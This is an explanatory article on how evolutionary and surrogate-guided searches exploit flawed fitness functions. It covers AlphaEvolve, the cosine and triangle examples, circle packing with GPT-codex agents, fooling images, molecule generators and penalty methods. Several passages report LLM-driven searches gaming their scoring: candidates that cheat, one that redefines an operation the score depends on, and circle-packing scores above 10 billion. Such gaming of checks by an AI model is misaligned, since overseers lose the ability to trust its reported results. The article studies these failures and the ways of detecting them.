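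In another problem, every candidate was valid, but the scoring introduced impossible combinations. A graph here is a set of points with links between some of them, and a graph with many links must contain at least a certain number of triangles. Mathematicians already knew the exact minimum for every density of links. To test whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover these minimums, the team asked it for 100 graphs and plotted each graph's density of triangles against its density of links. They joined the plotted points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

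AlphaEvolve achieved a smaller area than the one under the proven minimum curve. That curve bulges upwards in places, and a straight line across a bulge runs below it, through combinations of links and triangles that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

The team replaced the straight lines with a cautious estimate. The minimum density of triangles never falls as the density of links rises, and it rises at most three times as fast. The team therefore drew a flat line to the left of each plotted point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above any of these lines, so the new score could never be better than the true curve's score. With this change, the search converged on the correct curve.

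The same approach repairs the cosine example. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size and the test points are a distance h apart, every point between them is within h/2 of a test point, so f can be at most Lh/2 lower there than at the nearest test point. The program can therefore require f to be at least Lh/2 at every test point, which guarantees that f is never negative between them. For n = 10, the lowest average that passes is 0.568 with 101 points and 0.508 with 1,001 points, both slightly worse than the true optimum of 0.5.

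Thorough checks are slow, and a search needs many of them. For one problem, the team compared a fast scoring program that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. For others, they blocked the flaws they could foresee. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, for example, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise have scored well through rounding errors. The false result about triangles was easy to recognise because the right answer was already known, but on an open problem a score slightly better than the truth looks like a discovery.

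### Catching false winners

AlphaEvolve's developers have since tried to catch such flaws before a search begins. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used the system on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. While a user set up an experiment, an AI "critique agent" checked the set-up for flaws the developers had seen before.

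The agent was good at finding these familiar flaws, but false high scores remained common once a search was under way. One mathematician reported that runs that seemed to be going well often turned out to be cheating. In another case, a candidate program redefined a basic operation that the score depended on. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring program, but that program has to handle whatever a candidate returns. Like a fitness function, a list of familiar flaws is limited to what somebody has already thought of.

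The mathematicians coped by starting with short runs, looking at pictures of the results, and tightening the score before starting a run of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues drew on interviews, messages and usage records, but did not count how many flaws the agent caught or missed. They acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited.

Another approach is to inspect each candidate during the search. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system in which a second AI agent reads every candidate's code after it is scored. If the agent decides that the code exploits the scoring, the candidate cannot become a parent. This is meant to stop a candidate with an undeserved high score from filling the population with its descendants.

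Their test problem was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. Without the second agent, the highest recorded score for the stronger of two language models was above 10 billion. That score is impossible because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

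Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 from the runs without the second agent and then compared the best remaining results. They also varied whether the model could consult a database of earlier attempts:

| Model | Database | Best sum with second agent | Best sum without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex (stronger) | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex (stronger) | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
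| gpt-5.1-codex-mini (weaker) | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini (weaker) | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The paper argues that the inspections improved the stronger model's results, but these figures do not support that. The second agent did not lead to a better valid result in any row. Each figure is the best of only two runs, so the small differences mean little. The inspections also used part of a fixed budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates.

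The agent flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's candidates for exclusion with the database and 7.8 per cent without it, but none of the weaker model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit scoring flaws more often, which is plausible but rests on two models and one problem. A simple upper limit worked well here because the false scores were enormous and the true optimum is almost known. If nobody knows how high a legitimate score could be, reading the candidates may be the only way to find false scores.

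### Odd designs that work

A user could avoid many false winners by rejecting anything that looks strange, but would also throw away good results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of the same 67 problems and matched it in 36.

Some of these valid results look as odd as the false ones. In one problem, the goal is to make a certain combination of a function with itself resemble a flat block as closely as possible, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The best earlier result was about 0.902. AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found it difficult to plot. The function that their numerical integration failed on was also highly irregular, but the step function's score is more reliable because a computer can calculate it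 directly from the heights of the steps.

In another case, a surprising result exposed a mistake by the mathematicians. They believed they had a complete description of the region in which a certain inequality about polynomials holds. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that ruled out everything outside that region, but it repeatedly failed to rule out a slightly larger region, which turned out to be the correct one. The problem required the roots of each polynomial to add up to zero, and the mathematicians had overlooked that the extreme cases they relied on break this condition. One such case called for an odd number of real roots, all of the same non-zero size, but an odd number of terms that are each +a or −a cannot add up to zero. The search had applied the constraint correctly. The mathematicians then proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician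 later proved.

Practical designs can also be tested outside the search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule evolved by AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. The figures are the company's own, but a rule could not get through a year of daily use just by exploiting a flaw in its fitness function. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and this change had to pass a separate verification.

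Strangeness is therefore a reason to test a design, not a fault in itself. The most useful test is independent of the fitness function or simulator that selected the design, because running the same program again would only repeat the same error.

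## Learned prediction models used as fitness functions

A genetic algorithm often has to score tens of thousands of candidates, which is impractical if each score requires a long simulation or a laboratory experiment. Users can instead test a limited number of candidates, train a model (usually called a surrogate) to predict the results, and use its predictions as the fitness function.

Narayanan (2023), in *A Data-driven Recommendation Framework for Optimal Walker Designs*, applied this approach to walking frames for patients. Optimising a frame typically takes more than 100,000 simulations. Narayanan simulated 5,006 frames, each described by 16 parameters, and trained a surrogate to predict eight properties, including mass and strength.

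Narayanan discarded about 66 per cent of the generated designs before the simulations because of faults such as a crosspiece above the top of the frame. Another 394 designs passed these checks but failed to build in the simulation software. The training data therefore contained no impossible frames. The surrogate still returns a number for any 16 values, including those that describe an impossible frame, whereas a simulator may stop with an error.

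That number can be misleading even if the surrogate is perfect for every case that could exist. Suppose someone trains a linear model on feasible profiles from the worked example and their exact fitness. The model recovers the fitness formula and makes no error for any possible person. It also gives the impossible 18-year-old the top score of 81, and no measurement could contradict that score because no such person exists.

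### Why the winner is usually overrated

Most surrogates also make errors on possible candidates. Suppose that N candidates have the same true value, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The candidate with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error, so the surrogate overestimates the winner's value on average.

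Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for the expected size of this error:

s × (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

On average, the winner is overrated by about 1.5s for N = 10, 2.5s for N = 100, 3.2s for N = 1,000 and 3.9s for N = 10,000. The overrating keeps growing slowly as N increases, so a longer search makes the prediction for its winner less trustworthy.

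Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It weakens when the candidates' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper. If the true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation t, the average overrating is the figure above multiplied by s/√(s² + t²). With t = s and 100 candidates, the winner is overrated by about 1.8s, but its true value is also about 1.8s above the average. Selecting by an imperfect score is therefore useful as long as the errors are about the same size everywhere.

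A surrogate model's errors rarely have the same spread for all candidates, because the model is usually most accurate near its training data. Suppose that its errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of s for candidates that resemble the training data and 3s for those that do not. Of 1,000 candidates with equal true value, 990 are familiar and ten are unfamiliar. The highest estimate among the 990 is about 3.2s too high on average, and the highest among the ten is about 4.6s too high. The candidate with the highest estimate overall is unfamiliar about 77 per cent of the time, although only 1 per cent of the candidates are.

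If half of the 1,000 candidates are unfamiliar, the winner is practically always one of them and is overrated by an average of 9.1s. The winner would almost always be unfamiliar even if every unfamiliar candidate were truly worse by 3s.

These figures assume that the candidates are a random sample. A genetic algorithm breeds from the candidates with the highest predictions, and similar candidates tend to have similar errors. The search can therefore move step by step toward candidates with large errors, whereas a random sample would include them only by chance.

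### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Users commonly judge a surrogate by R², the share of the variation in the true scores that its predictions account for. A perfect model has an R² of 1. Narayanan's surrogate reached 0.9989 for a frame's mass but −4.98 for the handles' movement in one direction under load. That is worse than predicting the average every time, so Narayanan made little use of that output.

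Even an R² of 0.9989 would not guarantee a good choice. Suppose that 10,000 candidates have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a surrogate predicts all of them exactly except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. Its R² is 0.9988, yet the candidate with the highest predicted score is the worst one. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that an R² arbitrarily close to 1 is compatible with the worst possible choice.

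They also compared predicted with true scores on tasks where they knew every candidate's true score. One task was to choose among 1,152 settings of a machine-learning method. They trained a linear surrogate only on settings from the worse half, as might happen at a company whose past designs were all mediocre. The surrogate predicted a score of 0.43 for the chosen setting, but the true score was 0.34, a gap of 22 per cent of the range of scores. The best setting scored higher than the chosen one by 38 per cent of the range.

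Other surrogates did much better than their average accuracy suggested. Some random forests (models that average many decision trees) and nearest-neighbour models badly overrated up to a third of randomly chosen candidates. But as the number of candidates grew, they badly overrated the winner less often, and the rate eventually fell to zero. Both kinds of model average the scores of training examples, so they cannot predict a score above the highest in their training data. This limit, which a linear model lacks, probably protected them from such errors.

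Linear surrogates were unpredictable. On another task, Ma and Zhao trained two of them the same way, and each badly overestimated about a quarter of random candidates. When they used each surrogate to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, one never badly overestimated the selected candidate and the other always did.

The order of the predictions matters more than their exact values when selecting the best candidate. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) therefore trains surrogates to rank candidates correctly and reports better results than twenty existing methods. However, the training data still contain no information about how unfamiliar candidates rank.

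### Images that fool classifiers

In the best-known demonstration with an evolutionary algorithm, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images, using a neural network's confidence that an image belonged to a class as the measure of fitness. They used two networks. One recognised handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent. The other, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and put the right class first a little more than half the time.

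The team hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. For the digits, they first let each pixel change separately. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images that looked like static but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

AlexNet was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59 per cent, though images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent. The team then used an encoding that tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns. After 5,000 generations the median was 88.11 per cent, similar to that for real photographs. People who did not know the intended class still could not recognise most of the images.

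These images often had real features of the class without the rest of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The score therefore rose with the number of copies, even in arrangements that no real object has.

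Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier has to divide the whole space of possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to baseballs can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region can receive high confidence even if it is far from any photograph.

They also tried to correct the networks by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. With the digits, they repeated this for 15 rounds, and evolution still produced new fooling images with 99.99 per cent confidence. With AlexNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same encoding. It had partly learned to detect the encoding, so a user who relied on it would have lost good pictures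 along with bad ones.

### Molecules that exploit their scoring model

In drug design, a surrogate may predict whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for ways that searches guided by such predictions go wrong. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and re-examine the 2019 study's main experiment.

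For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues split the known molecules in half. They trained two random forests on the first half, differing only in their random seeds, and a third on the second half. One of the first two supplied the fitness scores. The other two models provided control scores, which the search never used. If a molecule was truly active, all three models should have rated it highly.

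Renz and colleagues then ran three search methods, including a genetic algorithm. The fitness kept rising, but the control scores stayed well below it and sometimes fell. The team concluded that the searches were exploiting peculiarities of one model and its data.

Langevin and colleagues tested this by setting aside a tenth of the molecules before training. The gap between the models' scores already existed for these molecules before any search. For one protein, the fitness model gave its top-rated molecules scores of 0.5 to 0.6, but the model trained on the other half of the data scored them below 0.2. Each dataset had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. When the researchers chose data and models for which the scores agreed on the set-aside molecules, and started the searches from those molecules, the gap almost disappeared.

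They therefore blame the surrogates more than the search methods. The two explanations are compatible, since selecting by one unreliable score, whether from a list or with a genetic algorithm, favours candidates whose scores are too high. Their result implies that a user can detect much of the problem before starting a search by checking whether equally good models agree about the highest-scoring known cases.

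A molecule can be unusable even when the models agree on its score. According to a summary in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, *On Failure Modes* also found high-scoring molecules with highly reactive parts, nitrogen–fluorine bonds and chains that chemists could not realistically make. In the improved experiments by Langevin and colleagues, one method still produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The fitness function scored only predicted activity, not whether a molecule was stable or could be made.

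### Designs from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the user cannot run any new tests during the search. The task is then to find the best design from a fixed set of past results, which researchers call offline model-based optimisation. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared methods on seven such tasks. Each method submitted 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials:

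| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, one surrogate | Gradient ascent, lowest of several surrogates | CbAS | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.054 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.927 | 0.953 |
| Gene sequence for protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.707 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.465 |
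| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.876 | 1.214 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.724 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 0.141 | 0.604 |

Gradient ascent changes a design in small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that adjusts its mutations toward directions that have raised the score. CbAS uses a generative model of the designs in the data to keep the search near them. The scores are comparable only within a row.

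Gradient ascent on a single surrogate improved on the best design in the data on five tasks, but on the Ant robot it reached only about half the score of a design the user already had. CMA-ES did far worse than the data on the fluorescent protein but had the highest score in the table for the Ant robot, although that result varied widely between trials. Surrogate exploitation is therefore a serious risk but not a certainty, and whether a method fails can depend on the task.

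The comparison is lenient for every method, because 127 of the 128 designs can be worthless without affecting the result. In three of the tasks, including the protein task, the "true" score came from another trained model, which may have its own errors.

### Molecules and materials since 2025

Recent papers still treat this as unsolved. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies the key difficulty as searches ending up where the surrogate is unreliable. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) notes that errors build up as a search moves away from the data.

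These failures are still easy to reproduce with current models. *PairIT* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that proposes improved versions of a starting molecule. When its training rewarded only the predicted property, its output collapsed to molecules that the property model wrongly scored highly and that had almost nothing in common with the starting molecules. One success rate fell to 0 per cent for molecules meant to enter the brain and to 22 per cent for molecules meant to act against HIV.

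A similar problem occurred in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), where the reward grew without limit as a crystal's predicted energy fell further below that of known competing materials. The generator began to produce single-element crystals, which scored well without being better materials. The team stopped giving rewards where there were too few known materials for a reliable comparison, and gave every single-element crystal a fixed penalty. These changes fixed the problem, but the penalty would also reject a new and useful form of a pure element.

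The corrected approach can still be useful. With a simplified version of the reward, the share of crystals that counted as new, distinct and at least nearly stable rose from 13.4 to 39.3 per cent. The paper warns that this evaluation is partly circular, because one of the three models used to evaluate the results also predicted stability for the reward.

### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to reject any candidate that is too far from the training data. The user chooses a measure of distance and sets a limit based on how far known designs typically are from their neighbours. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses the distance from a new wing to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. The limit was fixed in advance with separate calibration data, and the search could not select a wing beyond it.

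For molecules, *PairIT* uses Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Rejecting molecules with a similarity below 0.2 to the starting molecule prevented the collapse, as did a penalty for low similarity. The 0.2 limit slightly reduced predicted activity.

Closeness does not guarantee feasibility. A limit that allows a change of two years can't distinguish between the two 30-year-olds in the worked example, only one of whom is feasible. Distance also depends on how the user weights the inputs, and a limit that makes sense for one input may be far too loose for another. The search will also miss any real improvement beyond the limit, which is a serious drawback if the data contain only mediocre designs.

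### Training the surrogate to score unfamiliar inputs low

Trabucco and colleagues propose to change the surrogate instead. Their conservative objective models are neural networks that learn from their own likely mistakes:

1. Take a design from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, as a search would.
2. Train the surrogate to give the resulting design a lower score.
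3. At the same time, train it to give designs in the data higher scores, so that the predictions do not all sink together.
4. Also train it to match the known scores, and repeat the whole process with other designs.

The quantity to minimise is

The model is trained to minimize ½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction for the designs found by ascent − average prediction for the data).

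The weight α controls how cautious the surrogate is. The surrogate still overrates unfamiliar designs if α is too small, but if α is too large, it gives every departure from the data a low score and the search stays where it started. The final search begins at the best design in the data and takes the same number of steps as in training.

This was the only method in the comparison to beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks. On the Hopper controller, it scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method. Where ordinary surrogates already worked, it scored only slightly lower. On the DNA task, it scored 0.945, against 0.977 for gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate, a difference within the variation between trials.

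The theoretical guarantee covers only the designs found by the ascent. With a large enough α and under several assumptions, predictions for those designs will on average be no higher than their true scores. A genetic algorithm can make a large jump by mutation or crossover and land where the training never lowered the predictions. To protect such a search, the user would probably have to produce the designs in step 1 with the same genetic algorithm.

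A cautious surrogate can also keep a search from reaching a good design. *ROMO* (2023) considers searches that have to start from mediocre designs. These usually have to pass through unfamiliar designs to reach a good one, so the surrogate needs to be reliable along the whole route. If it scores everything unfamiliar low, there may be no path of rising scores for the search to follow.

Surrogates trained to give cautious estimates do not always do so. Ma and Zhao trained surrogates to predict a low estimate that the true score should exceed about 80 per cent of the time. On one task, two models trained the same way were each used to choose the best of 100 candidates. With one model, the winner's true score fell below the low estimate 30 per cent of the time, but the other model did not have this problem.

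### Subtracting the uncertainty

A surrogate may also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The user can then replace the fitness by

prediction − k × estimated standard deviation of the error,

where k sets the degree of caution. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several surrogates and measure how much they disagree. Taking the lowest of their predictions, as in one column of the table above, has a similar effect. It raised the Ant robot's score from 0.293 to 0.479, which was still below the best design in the data.

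In the earlier example with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar candidates, the best estimates in the two groups are too high by about 3.0s and 9.1s without a deduction. With k = 2, the familiar candidates lose 2s and the unfamiliar ones 6s. This leaves overestimates of 1.0s and 3.1s, so an unfamiliar candidate still usually scores highest. The overestimates become equal at k = 3.0, or at about 3.7 with ten times as many candidates. A value of k that worked in a short trial may therefore be too low for a longer search.

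At k = 4, a familiar candidate usually wins. But an unfamiliar candidate's score now drops by 12s and a familiar one's by only 4s, so the unfamiliar candidate needs a true advantage of 8s to tie on average, and many real improvements will be smaller than that.

All of this assumes the estimated uncertainty is right, but surrogates that share training data can make the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, images for 231 of the 1,000 classes still scored at least 90 per cent confidence.

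Checking the uncertainty on random candidates does not solve this. Ma and Zhao used 120 true tests to calculate a margin that should have failed for at most 20 per cent of candidates. It worked for random candidates but failed for up to 99 per cent of those the surrogates selected.

### Requiring a minimum density

Nguyen and colleagues suggested another remedy, using a generative model to estimate how densely real cases occur around any input. The search would reject candidates below a minimum density, however high their predicted score. Unlike a simple distance measure, such a model can in principle learn which values occur together.

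Results with this type of method are mixed. CbAS raised the Ant robot's score to 0.876, three times that of plain gradient ascent. On the Hopper controller it reached 0.141, although the data already contained a design with a score of 1. That task has 5,126 inputs and only 3,200 examples, and Trabucco and colleagues argue that it can be extremely hard to model which inputs are valid in such cases. A poor density model can thus lead to designs far worse than the best one already in the data.

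Even an accurate density model can assign a high density to a strange candidate. Suppose a design has 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed. The density is highest where every input equals its average, about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at a typical design. Yet almost no real design is close to average in every input, because there are far more ways to be somewhat unusual in a few. A minimum density requirement would accept the all-average candidate, and a search that also rewarded higher density would move towards it.

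Errors in the density model also let impossible combinations through. A model that treats the inputs as independent will accept a 24-year-old with 40 years of work experience if both values are common. More flexible models make subtler errors, and because the search can succeed only with candidates above the minimum density, it will favour those whose density the model overestimates.

### Testing the winners

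If new tests are possible, the user can correct the surrogate in the regions the search has reached. Abouhussein, Islam and Peet (2021) used this approach in *A Constraint Handling Approach with Guaranteed Feasibility for Surrogate Based Optimization* to find an efficient swimming motion for a simulated fish. They tested 20 motions, fitted a surrogate, and then repeatedly chose one new motion, simulated it and refitted the surrogate. A rule removed physically unrealistic motions before the surrogate scored them. The search reached an efficiency of 13.1 per cent after 58 simulations, while an evolutionary algorithm without a surrogate needed 735 to reach 11.6 per cent.

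The method deliberately favoured motions far from those already tested, whereas a search on fixed data should favour candidates close to that data. An overrated candidate does much less harm if the next simulation reveals the error and improves the surrogate.

Antoniuk, Li and colleagues found the same advantage with molecules in *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025). They repeatedly ran quantum-chemical simulations of newly generated molecules and retrained their models on the results. Only this approach produced molecules with properties beyond the range of the original data, by up to 0.44 standard deviations. When they also used the simulated stability to guide generation, the share of stable molecules was 3.5 times that of the next-best method.

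However, testing only the candidates with the highest predictions can waste tests. On artificial problems, Ma and Zhao compared several rules for choosing which candidates to test and add to the training data. Always choosing the highest predictions needed the most tests to produce a surrogate that they could certify as reliable. In one comparison it took 1,800 tests, against 600 for random choice, and on some problems it kept collecting data around false peaks.

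They mainly recommend letting the surrogate propose candidates freely but basing every conclusion on true tests. With this rule, a badly trained surrogate wasted tests but did not lead to false conclusions. They also recommend checking a surrogate on the kind of candidates it will select, by repeatedly drawing a set of random candidates, letting the surrogate pick a winner, and testing only that winner. After 120 such checks on a task with 15,625 small neural networks, the surrogate found designs in the top 1 per cent with 25 times fewer true tests than random search. For a project that needed 100 such designs, the saving was 14-fold after counting the true tests used for the checks and training data.

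Such a check applies only to one trained surrogate and one way of generating candidates. A genetic algorithm changes its population in every generation, so checking random candidates may be a poor way to predict where a long run will end. The user would have to test the best candidates from complete runs and repeat the check after retraining the surrogate.

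## Penalties and ranking rules for infeasible candidates

A genetic algorithm can apply constraints at selection, where infeasible candidates may appear in the population but lose to feasible ones, either always or most of the time. The methods differ mainly in how harshly they treat candidates that narrowly violate a constraint. This matters because the easiest way to reach a good feasible candidate is sometimes to go through infeasible ones.

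### Rejecting every infeasible candidate

The simplest method is to discard each infeasible candidate and generate another in its place. It has no settings to choose and guarantees a feasible final answer. In the worked example, where about 56 per cent of profiles are feasible, filling a starting population of 100 takes about 180 random profiles. For the largest record-matching program, where about one setting in 50,000 is valid, filling the same population takes about five million random settings. For a large operating system, the method may never succeed.

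If the first population contains no feasible candidates, rejection also gives the search no guidance, because it treats candidates that narrowly violate the constraints the same as those that violate them badly. Michalewicz concludes in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* that rejection may work reasonably well if the feasible set is convex and fills a fair share of the search space. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

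Rejection can also hold back a search that already has feasible candidates. The 24-year-old graduate from the worked example, (24, 16, 2), has a fitness of 22, and any single mutation that raises it breaks the rule. One leads to (24, 20, 2), where the age is four years too low. If that profile survived for a generation, a second mutation could raise the age to 28 and produce a feasible profile with a fitness of 28. With rejection, the search has to change the age first, which lowers the fitness to 20 before it can rise.

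### Static penalties

A penalty lets infeasible candidates compete at a disadvantage. In the worked example, the penalised fitness is

F = f − r × v, with v = max(0, 6 + S + W − A),

where r, the penalty factor, is the number of points deducted for each missing year. The best profile depends on r:

| Penalty factor r | Best profile (age, schooling, work) | Fitness | Violation in years | Penalised fitness |
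|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (18, 20, 50) | 81 | 58 | 81 − 58r |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | (70, 20, 50) | 55 | 6 | 55 − 6r |
| Above 1 | (70, 20, 44) | 49 | 0 | 49 |

Lowering the age by a year adds half a point and a year of violation, so it raises the penalized score as long as r is below 0.5. An extra year of work adds a whole point, so it raises the penalized score until r reaches 1. The middle row is the most misleading because its profile looks as ordinary as that of the earlier 68-year-old.

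These thresholds depend on the units. If the violation is in months, the upper threshold is 1/12 instead of 1, and if all fitness values are ten times as large, it is 10. In a real problem the user rarely knows the threshold in advance.

With several constraints, each can have its own factor:

F(x) = f(x) − Σⱼ rⱼ × vⱼ(x)^β.

The exponent β is normally 1 or 2 (Coello Coello, 2002, *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*). Squaring penalizes large violations heavily and small ones lightly. If the profiles could contain fractions of a year, a squared penalty would never produce a feasible winner in this example. Going k years over the limit would add k points and subtract r × k², so the best k would be 1/(2r). Even with r = 10, the winner would be about 18 days over the limit.

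One elaborate penalty method defines several levels of violation for each constraint and gives each level its own penalty factor. With five constraints and four levels, the user has to choose 45 numbers. Michalewicz reports that the results depended heavily on these choices. Moderate factors could lead the search to an infeasible answer, and very large ones had the same effect as rejecting infeasible candidates.

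A cruder penalty only counts broken constraints. The worked example has one constraint, so every infeasible profile would lose the same number of points, whether it is two years short or 58. The penalty would have to exceed 32 points to stop the 18-year-old from winning. Coello Coello cites an early study by Richardson and colleagues, which found that penalties based on distance from feasibility work better than counts. If there are few constraints and few feasible solutions, counts alone are unlikely to lead to any feasible solution.

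### Why a penalty can be too large

A very large penalty factor can make the search harder. In the worked example, any factor r above 1 makes the right profile win, but a factor between 1 and 2 also makes it easier to find. Raising the graduate's schooling from 16 to 20 years adds eight points of fitness and four years of violation, so the penalised fitness rises if r is below 2. The search can then correct the age. If r is above 2, any one mutation lowers the graduate's score, just as with rejection.

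The harm is greater when an infeasible gap separates two feasible regions. Suppose a machine can run at any speed x from 0 to 100, except that speeds between 40 and 60 cause dangerous vibration. Its fitness is 100 − |x − 57|, which peaks at 57, inside the forbidden band, so the best feasible speed is 60. The violation is the distance to the nearest safe speed. With any penalty weight r above 1, 60 has the highest penalized fitness.

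If the whole starting population lies below 40 and a mutation changes the speed by at most 5, the population will gather at 40. To reach 60, its descendants have to cross the gap:

| Speed | Fitness | Violation | Penalised fitness, r = 1.1 | Penalised fitness, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| 45 | 88 | 5 | 82.5 | 38 |
| 50 | 93 | 10 | 82 | −7 |
| 55 | 98 | 5 | 92.5 | 48 |
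| 60 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

With r = 1.1, a candidate at speed 50 still beats every feasible candidate below 39, so it has a good chance of leaving offspring. With r = 10, it loses to every feasible candidate, and the search will probably stay at 40, which is feasible but has a fitness 14 points below the best.

Coello Coello recommends the "minimum penalty rule", which means keeping the penalty just above the level at which an infeasible candidate would score best. The rule is hard to apply because users often don't know where the feasible region ends, for example when they can only check whether a candidate meets the constraints by running a simulator.

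### Penalties that change during the run

A dynamic penalty starts low, so that the search can explore, and rises with each generation t. Joines and Houck's version, which both surveys describe, is

F(x) = f(x) − (C × t)^α × Σⱼ vⱼ(x)^β.

They used C = 0.5, with α and β set to 1 or 2. If both exponents are 1, the factor in the worked example is 0.5t. It passes the threshold of 1 in generation 3 and exceeds 2 from generation 5 onwards, so it is in the useful range for very little of a run of several hundred generations. The schedule doesn't adjust to the scale of the problem, so if all fitness values were 100 times as large, the factor would not pass the threshold until after generation 200.

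This may help explain Michalewicz's results with the method. With C = 0.5 and both exponents set to 2, some runs converged early on an infeasible solution, and others on a feasible solution far from the best.

An adaptive penalty responds to the search itself. A common rule looks at the best candidate in each of the last k generations:

- If all of them were infeasible, multiply r by b.
- If all of them were feasible, divide r by c.
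- Otherwise, leave r unchanged.

Suppose b = 2, c = 1.5, the starting factor is 0.3, and the search always finds the best profile for the current factor. The factor then rises to 0.6 and 1.2, falls to 0.8, rises to 1.6, and keeps moving above and below 1. This method finds the threshold without the user's help, but the run may end while the factor is too low, so the user should save the best feasible candidate found during the run.

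Adaptive rules still have settings, here b, c and k. Deb and Agrawal say in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms* that the variations researchers have tried are problem-specific and do not generalise. A more recent review in *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes one well-known self-adaptive penalty as highly sensitive to its factors.

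### Deb's rules

Deb (2000), in *An efficient constraint handling method for genetic algorithms*, avoids penalty factors by comparing candidates in pairs:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher fitness wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Deb's rules suit tournament selection, which only requires deciding which of two candidates is better. In the earlier crossover example, the impossible 24-year-old had a fitness of 48 and the feasible 60-year-old only 4. A penalty factor of 1.1 reduces the 24-year-old's score to 12.8, which is still above 4, but Deb's rules always rank the 60-year-old higher.

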